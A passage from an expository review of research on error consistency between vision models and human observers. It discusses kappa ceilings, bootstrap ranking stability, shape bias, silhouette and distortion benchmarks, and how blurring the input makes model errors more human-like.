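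The researchers measured how stable the whole ranking is by comparing the original order with the order in each resample, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that stayed in order minus the share that changed places. The average was 0.88. If no models are tied, the two shares add up to 1, so 94% of pairs kept their order and 6% changed places. The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, so about 80 of them change places in a typical resample. The paper gives the chance that a pair keeps its order as 88%, which contradicts its own definition of τ.

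Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap is a strict test. All the models saw the same images, so an unusually hard sample tends to lower or raise several scores together. As *More Accurate, Less Human* notes, a paired bootstrap would be more sensitive. It would calculate κ for both models on the same images in each resample and record the difference. If clearly more than 95% of these differences lay on one side of 0, the test would distinguish the models, even if their separate intervals overlapped. It might distinguish some models ranked next to each other on model-vs-human.

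Brain-Score was harder to check because it doesn't store the models' individual answers. It divides its raw values by the κ between people, so the researchers first reversed that division. They then used the copying model to generate artificial answers with the right κ, one set for each person in each condition. This also required the vision model's accuracy, which they didn't have.

The researchers could narrow down the accuracy, however, because a given κ is possible only for certain accuracies. If a person is 75% accurate and κ is 0.5, the model's accuracy must lie between 50% and 90%. Outside that range, the highest possible κ would be below 0.5. The researchers assumed an accuracy in the middle of the possible range. They also tried the lowest possible accuracy, which gave the narrowest intervals.

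Among the 30 models with the highest κ, a CLIP-trained vision transformer came first. With the mid-range accuracies, any of the top ten models could have been second. This analysis is less certain than the model-vs-human one because it uses simulated answers, but a leaderboard that gives each model a single rank clearly overstates the precision of the ranking.

### The highest κ a model could reach

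The cap applies to one pair of observers. A benchmark compares a model's answers with those of several people who disagree with each other, so the best possible score is less obvious. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* calculates it for the model-vs-human benchmark by searching for the pattern of right and wrong answers with the highest average κ to the human observers.

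Trying every pattern would be impossible, because 160 images already allow 2¹⁶⁰ of them. The calculation becomes easy once we fix the number of images the ideal observer gets right. Its accuracy p is then fixed too, and so is its expected agreement with each person. Every image now adds a fixed amount to the average κ if the ideal observer gets it right. Apart from a constant multiplier, that amount is

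wᵢ = Σⱼ (Tⱼᵢ − qⱼ) / (p + qⱼ − 2pqⱼ)

where Tⱼᵢ is 1 if person j was right on image i and 0 otherwise, and qⱼ is that person's accuracy. The denominator is 1 − c_exp for that person. If everyone has the same accuracy, the weight depends only on how many people were right on the image.

The best pattern with, say, 100 right answers is therefore right on the 100 images with the highest weights. The researchers repeated this for every possible number of right answers in each condition and kept the best result. (They credit the formula to a GPT-5 Pro model, which derived it from their description of the problem, and they checked it themselves.)

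Averaged over the benchmark, the highest possible κ is 0.674, reached at 67% accuracy. The human observers average 72% accuracy and a κ of 0.43 with each other. To find out what is possible at other accuracies, the researchers kept every combination of accuracy and κ that no other combination beat on both, and merged these across conditions into a curve called the Pareto frontier. A model on the frontier can't gain accuracy without losing κ, or vice versa.

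As accuracy nears 100%, the frontier falls towards 0 because a nearly perfect model makes too few errors to share many of a person's. For one person and one model, if the person is right on 72% of images, κ can reach 1 when the model has the same accuracy, but only 0.44 when the model is at 90%, 0.24 at 95% and 0.05 at 99%. When the researchers varied the accuracy of CLIP-type models by blurring the images, κ tended to be highest where the models' accuracy matched people's.

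The maximum, 0.674, is far above the human ceiling because the ceiling is the average agreement between two individuals, each of whom makes some errors that nobody else makes. An observer who made only the common errors could agree with each person better than people agree with one another.

For example, three people each see 100 images. All three get the same 10 wrong, and each also gets 10 wrong that the other two get right. Each person is 80% accurate, and κ is 0.375 for every pair. A model that gets only the 10 shared images wrong has a κ of 0.62 with each person.

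The paper gives a different example, with one person who is always right, another who is always wrong, and a model that is right half the time. The example works for raw agreement, since the model matches each person on half the images while the two people never match each other, but not for κ, which is 0 for all three pairs.

Real people can also be unusually typical of their group. In the silhouette data of *More Accurate, Less Human*, the κ between one person and the average of the other nine was as high as 0.616, above the human ceiling of 0.489. The best models scored between 0.54 and 0.59. The paper treats these scores as matching human consistency, not exceeding it, partly because the confidence interval of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes the ceiling.

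The exact maximum also depends on how many people took part. With one participant it would be 1, because the ideal observer could reproduce that person's results on every image. With four participants, the ideal observer can still fit some of their lucky guesses and careless mistakes, which no model could predict from the images alone. The maximum of 0.674 is exact for the people in model-vs-human, but a larger group would probably have given a lower value.

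## Errors on distorted, texture-swapped and silhouette images

In experiments from 2020 and 2021, people largely agreed with each other about which altered photographs were hard, and models agreed with people much less. Models have since become more accurate than people on many such images, and on a small set of silhouettes a few models now agree with people as much as people agree with each other. Differences in accuracy explain part of both agreement results, so a κ from these experiments means little without the corresponding accuracies.

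### Which answer counts as correct in a cue conflict

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to much deeper designs such as ResNet-152. The images were 1,280 cue conflicts, 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes.

When shape and texture conflict, the experimenters count only the shape as correct, which fits how people usually respond. For a cat with elephant skin, they therefore mark a network wrong whether it answers "elephant" or "oven".

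The choice of shape or texture as the correct label affects κ only because observers sometimes give a third answer. If every observer always answered with either the shape or the texture, switching the label would make every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. Two observers who were both right or both wrong on an image would still match, so κ would stay the same. But suppose an image combines a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, and a person answers "dog" while a network answers "elephant". Both are wrong if shape is the label, so the image counts as a match, whereas only the person is wrong if texture is the label.

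On the cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. ResNet-50 gave so few shape answers that its κ with people could not have exceeded about 0.12. AlexNet, then eight years old, scored slightly higher than ResNet-50, at 0.080.

The copying model allows a fairer comparison. With the person as the reference, a κ of 0.068 at accuracies of 78% and 18% gives a p_copy of about 0.13, which means that ResNet-50 gave the shape answer about 13 percentage points more often on images that a typical person got right than on images that person got wrong. For two equally accurate people with a κ of 0.331, the difference is 33 points. ResNet-50 still matched a person much less closely than another person did, but the gap is smaller than the raw κ values suggest.

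Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a painting. The repainting makes texture useless for telling categories apart, so a network has to learn shapes. Shape bias measures this effect as the share of shape answers among all answers that name either the shape or the texture. The standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21%. κ with people rose to 0.098 in a network with a shape bias of 35%, and to 0.195 in one with a shape bias of 81%.

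The paper concludes that networks that rely on shape make more human-like errors. That's probably true, but a network that gives more shape answers also comes closer to people in accuracy, which raises the maximum possible κ. Without the accuracies of the retrained networks, we can't tell how much of the increase in κ comes from agreement about which shapes are hard to recognise.

### Line drawings, silhouettes and ordinary photographs

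On the line drawings, κ between people and networks was close to zero, but given their accuracies it could not have been much higher. People recognised 87% of the drawings on average and the networks 23%, and for a pair with those accuracies κ can't exceed about 0.08. ResNet-50 recognised only 14%, which puts its maximum below 0.05. A network with such low accuracy clearly doesn't process line drawings as people do, and κ adds very little to that evidence.

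The silhouettes were a better test. People recognised 75% of them, and the networks recognised between 24% and 56%. The paper's text gives the networks' average as 54%, but the individual accuracies in its appendix average 45%. With an average of 45%, the highest possible κ is about 0.42. Networks that did better on ImageNet tended to agree more with people on the silhouettes. ImageNet accuracy explained about a quarter of the variation in κ on these images, compared with less than 1% on cue conflicts and line drawings.

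Geirhos and colleagues included ordinary ImageNet photographs as a baseline. People and networks were both about 96% accurate on them, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had a lower κ with people. Only two people took part in that experiment, and with so few errors, this pattern could easily be due to which images they happened to miss.

The researchers concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies, and that eight years of progress on ImageNet had done little to change this except on silhouettes. The evidence from cue-conflict images is good because the networks prefer texture so strongly. Errors on line drawings are weaker evidence, since the networks recognise too few of the drawings.

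### Networks that make the same errors as each other

In all three experiments with altered images, the networks agreed with each other more than people did. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had the highest κ of any two networks, 0.793, although one has 121 layers and the other 18, and the layers are connected differently. Accuracy gaps are less of a problem in this comparison because most of the networks were similarly accurate. The agreement between networks makes combining their votes less useful than engineers might hope, since voting helps most when the networks fail on different images.

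*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* extended this analysis in 2021 to models trained without labels, models trained on images altered to fool them, and vision transformers. On sketches, nearly all made the same errors as standard convolutional networks. The researchers suspected that the training data was responsible. ImageNet photographs contain shortcuts, features that predict the label without defining the object, such as grass behind a cow. Any sufficiently flexible model trained on the same photographs may learn the same shortcuts.

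If that is right, changing the training data should alter a network's errors more than changing its design. A network too limited to learn the usual shortcuts should also make different errors. The researchers tested both predictions by comparing ResNet-50 with four other networks.

| κ between ResNet-50 and | Sketches | Repainted photographs | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
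| VGG-16 (different design, same data) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 (same design, trained on repainted photographs) | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, which sees only tiny patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The table mostly supports the idea. On every kind of image, two networks with the same design but different training data agreed less than two networks with different designs but the same training data. However, the difference was tiny on silhouettes, and the value of 0.09 for repainted photographs is hard to interpret. A network trained on repainted photographs should recognise many more of them than the standard ResNet-50, and that gap in accuracy would keep κ low regardless of what the two networks had learned.

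### What larger training sets changed

The 2021 benchmark covered 17 datasets and tested models trained on about one million to 940 million images. By then the best models had matched people in average accuracy, but κ between models and people was still lower than κ between one person and another.

| | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43% | 0.17 |
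| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 56% | 0.21 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101x1) | 14 million | 67% | 0.25 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 70% | 0.24 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.28 |
| People | | 72% | 0.43 |

BiT-M, SWSL and Noisy Student are conventional convolutional networks trained on much larger datasets. Two of the three had a higher κ than ResNet-50. Noisy Student was by far the most accurate model on the benchmark, but it agreed with people no better than AlexNet did.

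These averages combine two different patterns. On five datasets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue conflicts and blurred photographs), people were more accurate than most models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. Models with large training sets had the highest accuracy and the highest κ. On the other twelve datasets, including low contrast, noise, rotation and false colours, the better models were already more accurate than people, and further gains in accuracy did not raise κ.

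*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* treats the five datasets as the promising cases, where more data makes errors more human-like. But the arithmetic of κ would produce roughly this split anyway, because improvement moves a model closer to people if it starts below human accuracy and further away if it starts above. In the copying model, a network's κ with people rose from 0.21 to 0.36 when only its accuracy increased, although it shared no more of their difficulties than before.

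Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. The benchmark included five versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. As this training became stronger, average accuracy fell from 55% to 50%, while κ with people rose from 0.18 to 0.24. The training also increased shape bias, which must have raised κ on cue-conflict images, but these make up only one of the 17 datasets. That dataset's κ would have to rise by about 1 to raise the average by 0.06 on its own, so κ must have risen on other kinds of image as well.

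The results on sketches were the most encouraging at the time. CLIP and SWSL agreed with the seven people, who each classified 800 sketches, almost as much as those people agreed with each other. They were also the first models to agree more with people than with standard networks. Their high accuracy may have contributed to both findings, since it brought them closer to people and further from the standard networks.

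### Why CLIP had the highest score

CLIP differed from the standard networks in the amount of training data, the labels, the training method and the design, so any of these could have caused its lead. The researchers tried to separate their effects.

Noisy Student had a much lower κ than CLIP despite a training set of similar size, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain CLIP's higher κ. The comparison is imperfect because Noisy Student learned partly from labels produced by another network, while CLIP learned from web captions.

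CLIP might also have benefited from avoiding ImageNet's labelling mistakes. To test this, the researchers used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training images and trained new ResNet-50s on those labels. One version used only CLIP's top category for each image, and the other used its probabilities for all the categories. Neither was clearly better than an ordinary ResNet-50 in accuracy or in agreement with people, so training on CLIP's labels for ImageNet photographs did not pass on CLIP's advantage to a standard network.

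The remaining explanation was the training method, which teaches a model to match images with their captions. But OpenAI had also trained a ResNet-50 this way, and its accuracy on the distorted images was surprisingly poor. The version that led the benchmark used a vision transformer. The researchers concluded that the result came from the training method and the architecture together. This is reasonable, but it rests on a handful of models that also differ in other ways.

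It is also unclear how closely CLIP's training data resembled the distorted images. The researchers thought the data was unlikely to include many cue-conflict images, but the web has many black-and-white and low-contrast photographs. Some benchmark images that are out-of-distribution for ImageNet networks may therefore resemble images CLIP was trained on.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

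*LAION-C* addressed this problem in 2025 with six artificial distortions that hardly ever occur online, each at five levels of intensity. The researchers applied them to 273 photographs from each of 16 categories, producing more than 130,000 images, and tested 58 models. The categories differ from those of the earlier experiments and include fish, fruit, snakes and musical instruments.

Nineteen people completed 600 trials each, for a total of 11,400. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the standard experiment, and then had two seconds to respond. This gave them time to look around the image, so the usual objection that people only got a glance doesn't apply.

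The table below shows accuracy averaged over the five levels. The best model for each distortion is the highest-scoring one with published results.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace the tiles of the image | 51% | 58% | 54% |
| Glitched: strips and colour channels shift sideways | 71% | 79% | 78% |
| Vertical lines: short coloured strokes replace the image | 44% | 55% | 58% |
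| Stickers: patches of other photographs cover the image | 29% | 36% | 53% |
| Geometric shapes: squares, circles and stars cover the image | 34% | 40% | 81% |
| Luminance checkerboard: alternate squares become lighter or darker | 53% | 63% | 99% |

The best models scored about the same as the best people on the first three distortions and far higher on the other three. Averaged over all six, a large vision transformer called EVA-G scored 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the "best human observer". Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the human figure is the average of six top scores from different people and, if anything, overstates human performance. GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%), two vision-language models from 2024 that answer in text, both beat the average person's 47.0%.

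The κ results are much less informative. The graph's caption gives a range of 0.15 to 0.45 for κ between models and people, while the main text gives 0 to 0.4. The researchers compare this with the range for older models on the earlier benchmark and conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

That conclusion needs a human ceiling, meaning the κ between two people on the same images, which can't be calculated here because only one person saw each image. The best model's κ of 0.45 is low if two people would have reached 0.8, but if they would have reached only 0.45, the model is as consistent with people as they are with each other. The ceiling from the earlier benchmark can't be used instead, because its distortions, categories and viewing times were all different.

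The appendix describes comparing each model with a single list of all the human responses. If this comparison pooled the intensity levels, κ is too high, because mixing easy and hard images creates agreement by itself. Large gaps in accuracy, by contrast, lower κ. On the luminance checkerboard, the best model was right 99% of the time and the average person 53%, so κ for such a pair can't exceed about 0.03 over all levels together.

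Other evidence does suggest that the models succeed in a different way from people. The stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object, depending on the level, but some models still identify it. The researchers suspect that these models use the visible background, such as water around a boat, but didn't test this, for example by removing the background. They showed that plenty of information remains in the distorted images. After training on images with the same distortions, one model's accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on stickers and from 45% to 81% on mosaics.

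### Mild and severe distortions

Most of these results are averages over several levels of distortion, but levels of different distortions, such as a contrast of 10% and a rotation of 90 degrees, have no common unit. Xu and colleagues therefore sorted the conditions by how difficult they were for people. They used 31 models and 14 of the 17 datasets from the 2021 benchmark.

Their difficulty score starts from the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is accuracy. Unlike accuracy itself, log-odds don't bunch up near 100%. The score is

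Δ = (mean log-odds with distortion − mean log-odds without) / (standard deviation without)

People's log-odds of answering correctly on undistorted images averaged 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89%), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers everyone's accuracy to 75% gives log-odds of 1.10 and a score of about −3.7. At 50% accuracy, the score is −7.6.

Xu and colleagues sorted the scores into four groups by fitting a mixture of bell curves. The first group contains undistorted images and the mildest distortions, the near group contains moderate distortions, and the far group contains severe ones. People do no better than chance on the extreme group, so the researchers left it out when they ranked the models.

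The paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other about which models agree more with people. According to the abstract, convolutional networks agree more than vision transformers under moderate distortion, and less under severe distortion. The introduction states the reverse, but the results match the abstract. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks and vision-language models ranked significantly higher than vision transformers, which had a higher κ than convolutional networks only on blurred images. Under severe distortion, vision transformers and vision-language models ranked about equally, and both ranked significantly higher than convolutional networks, whose κ with people was close to 0 on blurred or noisy images.

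The ranking uses a combined score. For each condition, Xu and colleagues averaged κ and misclassification agreement, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. The reversal between moderate and severe distortion also appears in their results for κ alone.

Sorting images by human difficulty does not control for how difficult they are for models. Transformers were often more accurate than the other models on easy images, and convolutional networks fail badly on some severe distortions. κ tends to be low for a model that is much more accurate than people on mildly distorted images, and for one that recognises almost nothing when the distortion is severe. The reversal could therefore come largely from differences in accuracy. Comparing only models with similar accuracy in each condition, or reporting p_copy, would show how much of the reversal remains once accuracy is accounted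 for.

The families differ in training data as well as design. The vision-language models had much larger training sets than most of the others, so their consistently high rank may be due as much to data as to language. The "transformer" family includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network that had more training data than the rest of its group.

The human results have fewer of these complications. Xu and colleagues used class-level error divergence to compare which wrong categories people chose in different conditions. Conditions of similar difficulty produced more similar errors than conditions with the same type of distortion. For example, people's errors on slightly blurred photographs can be more like their errors on slightly noisy ones than their errors on heavily blurred ones. The effect of difficulty was almost four times as large as that of distortion type (a standardised difference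 of 0.60 compared with 0.16).

The researchers suggest that moderate distortion often leaves misleading cues that draw several people to the same wrong answer, while severe distortion removes those cues too, so people guess differently. Averaging over all distortion levels combines these two cases. Even when the levels were analyzed separately, people agreed with each other more than any of the 31 models agreed with them, but none of those models was a large system that answers in text.

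### Silhouettes and the human ceiling

*More Accurate, Less Human* tested 45 models, 30 of which answer in text, on 80 of the 160 silhouettes from the earlier experiments, five for each of the 16 categories. It reused the answers of the original ten people. The models that answer in text received each image and the list of categories.

People recognised 71.9% of these silhouettes, and 34 of the 45 models recognised more. Only four of those 34 also reached the human ceiling of 0.489 for error consistency.

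| | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85% | 0.493 |
| People | 72% | 0.489 |
| CLIP | 75% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 0.389 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 0.319 |
| ResNet-50 | 74% | 0.315 |

All the models in the table are at least as accurate as people, and most are within ten points of them. The highest κ possible at these accuracies is therefore well above the measured values, and the differences in κ between models mostly reflect which silhouettes each model got wrong. This makes the comparison more informative than the comparisons on line drawings or cue conflicts. Across all 45 models, accuracy and κ had a weak rank correlation of 0.38.

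With only 80 images, a few answers can decide whether a model reaches the ceiling. At Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy, the difference between a κ of 0.589 and 0.489 amounts to about three images on which the model matches everyone instead of no one. A 95% interval for a κ of about 0.5 is more than 0.4 wide at this sample size. The highest of 45 uncertain scores is also likely to be high partly by luck. GPT-5.4-Pro's result is the most doubtful of the four. Its κ exceeds the ceiling by 0.004 and is based on 74 images, because six silhouettes on which it gave no usable answer were excluded.

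The results are still good evidence that some models now come close to people on silhouettes. Nine further models that answer in text scored between 0.44 and 0.49, which is harder to attribute to luck than a single high score. But the change from earlier models is smaller than it sounds. In the 2021 data on the full set of 160 silhouettes, SWSL already had a higher average κ with people than three of the ten people did. The human ceiling is an average, and people who make unusual errors lower it.

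The models in the table were tested in different ways. To get a choice among the 16 categories from CLIP, ResNet-50 and the others that don't answer in text, the researchers averaged each model's internal representations of the other 80 silhouettes by category, then assigned each test image to the category with the closest average. This gave these models five labelled silhouettes per category, which probably explains much of why ResNet-50 recognised 74% of the silhouettes here and only 54% in 2020. Models that answer in text were given no labelled examples, although the silhouettes had been public for years and may have been in their training data.

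Newer models did not consistently agree more with people. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both scored well below Opus 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 5 was about level with ResNet-50, a design from 2015. The drop from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 amounts to about seven images. The share of silhouettes on which the model gave the most common human answer also fell, from 81% to 69%. The GPT score rose from 0.470 for GPT-5 to 0.510 for GPT-5.5, but the difference is too small to mean much with 80 images.

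A high κ on silhouettes is also weak evidence of human-like responses on other visual tasks. *More Accurate, Less Human* included three other tasks, one of which was choosing the odd one out among three objects, and the models' rankings agreed only weakly across tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the same odd object as most people in 40% of cases, compared with the 39% it would have scored by always choosing the same position.

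The leading models could be tested on more images without new human data, because ten people have already classified the 1,280 cue-conflict images, sixteen times as many as in the silhouette test. If a model's κ with people stayed above the ceiling of 0.331 on those images, chance would be a much less plausible explanation.

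## Why blurred input makes models err more like people

Blurring an image before a model classifies it usually makes the model's errors more like people's, without further training. Researchers found this while investigating why Imagen, Google's image generator, had an unusually high κ.

### An image generator used as a classifier

CLIP and the ImageNet networks are discriminative models, which map an image directly to a category. A generative model learns to produce images, often from a written description. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three generative models into classifiers and tested them on the 17 model-vs-human datasets.

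Imagen is a diffusion model, so it learned to make images by removing random noise. To classify a picture, the researchers added noise to it and had Imagen restore it once for each category, with prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog". They repeated this with different amounts of noise. The model's answer was the category whose restorations came closest to the original picture.

| | Input size in pixels | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
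|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 × 64 | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 × 512 | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 256 × 256 | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP | 224 × 224 | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| People | | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |

Imagen's κ was the highest known at the time. One possible reason was that it was trained to generate images. Since Hermann von Helmholtz in the 19th century, some scientists have argued that people recognise things by inferring what could have caused the image on the retina, which requires a model of how objects look. A generative model with human-like errors would fit that idea. The other possible reason was the noise added in diffusion training, which might lead a model to ignore fine texture and rely on overall shape.

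Jaini and colleagues tested the second idea on ResNet-50. When they added diffusion-style noise in both training and testing, shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but accuracy fell from 56% to 43% and κ fell from 0.21 to 0.18. With noise in training only, shape bias was 57% and κ was 0.24. Noise may therefore explain much of the shape bias, but it explains little of Imagen's agreement with people about which images are hard.

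The table is also evidence against generative training as the main reason for Imagen's κ, since Stable Diffusion and Parti are generative too and both had a lower κ than CLIP.

### What shape bias leaves out

Shape bias can rise while κ falls because shape bias leaves out every cue-conflict image on which the model names neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as for a model that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. The first model's answers on the other 90% of images count as errors when calculating κ.

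Kim and colleagues also point out that shape bias can rise simply because a model gets worse at recognising textures. This matters for blurred images because blur destroys fine texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that participants answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have nudged them towards shape and raised the human figure of 96%. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which favours texture in networks that pool evidence from the whole image.

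Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicting cues by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away much of the texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% on the shuffled images. This suggests the network depended mostly on small contours and parts, and less on texture than its shape bias implies. Blur weakens both texture and these small shapes, so a higher shape bias after blurring doesn't show which the model had been using.

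### Shrinking and blurring the input

Imagen also took smaller input images than the other models. The full system makes a 64 × 64 pixel image and enlarges it with two further models. Jaini and colleagues used only the first stage, so they had to shrink every test image to that size. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* argues that this shrinking explains Imagen's human-like errors.

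Vision scientists describe detail by its spatial frequency, which is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image or a given visual angle. An image 224 pixels wide can contain patterns of up to 112 cycles, but one 64 pixels wide can contain only 32. Shrinking an image is therefore a form of low-pass filtering, which keeps coarse patterns and removes fine ones. Gaussian blur does the same with a more gradual cutoff, by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings.

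The researchers tested their idea on OpenCLIP, an openly available CLIP-type model. They shrank each image to 64 × 64 pixels, enlarged it again and gave it to the unchanged model. In a separate test, they applied Gaussian blur of different strengths. A standard deviation of 2.5 pixels gave the best result. This blur halves the contrast of a pattern with about 17 cycles across the image and removes more than 90% of the contrast at 32 cycles.

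| | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 95% | 73% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring halved the gap between the best model and people, from 0.12 to 0.06. The gain appeared across the benchmark's distortions and in almost all the other models, including ordinary convolutional networks. Even stronger blur raised shape bias further but lowered κ. When the researchers removed coarse patterns instead of fine detail, both accuracy and κ were low.

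These results show that a model doesn't need generative training to make errors as human-like as Imagen's. They don't prove that small images explain Imagen's κ, because the researchers changed OpenCLIP's input, not Imagen's. But the other generative models received larger images and their κ was no higher than CLIP's, which is consistent with that explanation.

However, Stable Diffusion and Parti had a shape bias above 90% without such small images, so something else about these models or their training must have contributed to it.

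### What people see in 200 milliseconds

The people in these experiments looked at unblurred images, but much of the fine detail never reaches the visual cortex at full strength. The eye's optics blur the image slightly, the retina has a limited number of receptors, and early neural processing weakens some patterns more than others.

The contrast sensitivity function describes the combined effect. To measure it, experimenters show people striped patterns of different spatial frequencies and find the lowest contrast at which each pattern is visible. Sensitivity is 1 divided by that contrast. People are most sensitive to medium frequencies when they can look for a long time. When the patterns appear only briefly, the peak moves towards lower frequencies, and the function begins to resemble a low-pass filter.

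The filtering study calculated this function for a 200-millisecond presentation from measurements that Donald Kelly published in 1979. It then searched for the Gaussian blur that best matched it, giving more weight to coarse patterns because these contain most of the contrast in natural images. The best match had a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that gave the highest κ.

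Using the contrast sensitivity function itself as the filter gave a κ of 0.365. This is stronger evidence than the slightly higher value for blur, because the function comes from experiments with stripes and nobody adjusted it to improve κ. The filter still only approximates what people see, because the function describes the faintest patterns people can detect, while many edges in a photograph have much higher contrast.

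The researchers also trained a filter to maximise κ, which gave the 0.38 in the table. The filter had 12,544 adjustable values, more than there were images available, and the researchers tested it on the same images they had trained it on. To limit overfitting, they forced the filter to be smooth and penalised it for letting patterns through. The trained filter was again low-pass, but the penalty favoured removing any pattern that contributed little to κ. The gain of 0.01 over ordinary blur is too small to show that the trained filter would do better on new images.

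### How much comes from matching human accuracy

Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average. κ tends to be highest when two observers are equally accurate, so matching human accuracy could by itself explain part of the gain in κ.

The copying model from *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* gives a rough estimate of how κ would have changed if blurring had affected only the vision model's accuracy and left p_copy, the share of copied results, unchanged. κ would have gone from 0.28 to 0.26 with people as the reference, or to 0.31 with the vision model as the reference, neither of which is close to the observed 0.37.

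A more generous estimate uses the highest possible κ, which is 0.84 for accuracies of 78% and 72%. The original κ of 0.28 was a third of that. If the model had still reached a third of the maximum after its accuracy matched people's, κ would have been 0.33. Even on this estimate, accuracy accounts for only a little over half of the gain.

These estimates use average accuracies, whereas the benchmark calculates κ separately for each condition. A model that is much better than people at low contrast and much worse on rotated images could match their average while differing from them in both conditions. A matching average doesn't guarantee a high κ, since CLIP's accuracy in the first table was 71% but its κ was only 0.28.

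A better control would lower the model's accuracy to the human level in every condition without specifically removing fine detail, for example by adding noise. If κ rose as much as it did with blur, the type of filter would matter less than the paper suggests. The test that removed coarse patterns can't show whether this is the case because it reduced accuracy so drastically.

### Longer viewing times

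If blur works because it imitates a 200-millisecond glance, the errors of models given the same blurred images should match people's errors less closely when people can look for longer. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* does not test this. With more time, people would make too few errors on the benchmark for κ to be reliable, and many of the remaining errors would be lapses of attention. People would also move their eyes, which may cause different kinds of error.

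People recognise objects better when they can look at them for longer. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people rotated objects and asked them to choose between two labels. People chose correctly 69.8% of the time after 40 milliseconds of viewing, 88.4% after 150 milliseconds and 98.9% with unlimited time.

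People who saw each image for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as five networks with no language component, but they made different errors. Most people failed to recognise a jellyfish that resembled a lampshade, while the networks, which could use the pattern on its body, got it right. The networks labelled a stretcher as a matchstick, probably because of its legs, while people mostly recognised it from its overall structure. The researchers inferred from such examples that people relied on structure and networks on detail, which fits the idea that people receive less fine detail when they see an image briefly. However, the researchers had chosen almost half of the rotated images because another network got them wrong, which may have exaggerated the difference. Repeating the test with blurred images for the networks would show whether their errors become more like those of people at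 40 milliseconds.

Other evidence suggests that people ignore some detail even when they have plenty of time. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise at different spatial frequencies to photographs and gave people unlimited time to respond. Noise disrupted people's recognition mainly within a band one octave wide, meaning its upper frequency is twice its lower one. For the 76 networks they tested, the band was about two to four times as wide.

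A filter might therefore raise κ at longer viewing times too, but it would probably have to be a different one. The human band is typically centred between 28 and 56 cycles across the image. The blur that worked best for a 200-millisecond glance removes about 85% of the contrast at 28 cycles and almost all of it at 56. (Subramanian and colleagues caution that adding noise to a frequency band and filtering it out give different results in people.)

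The lack of errors at longer viewing times is easier to solve, because researchers can use harder images. In *LAION-C*, people made many errors even with 2.5 seconds per image. Its data can't provide a human ceiling, but researchers could use them to test whether blurring raises or lowers a model's κ with people.

### Blur during training and blur at test time

Training on blurred images also makes models err more like people, but its effect on κ has been smaller. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks on a mixture of sharp and blurred photographs. With strong blur in training, the networks' shape bias rose above 60%, and their errors became more consistent with people's. But according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, the networks' κ stayed well below 0.2.

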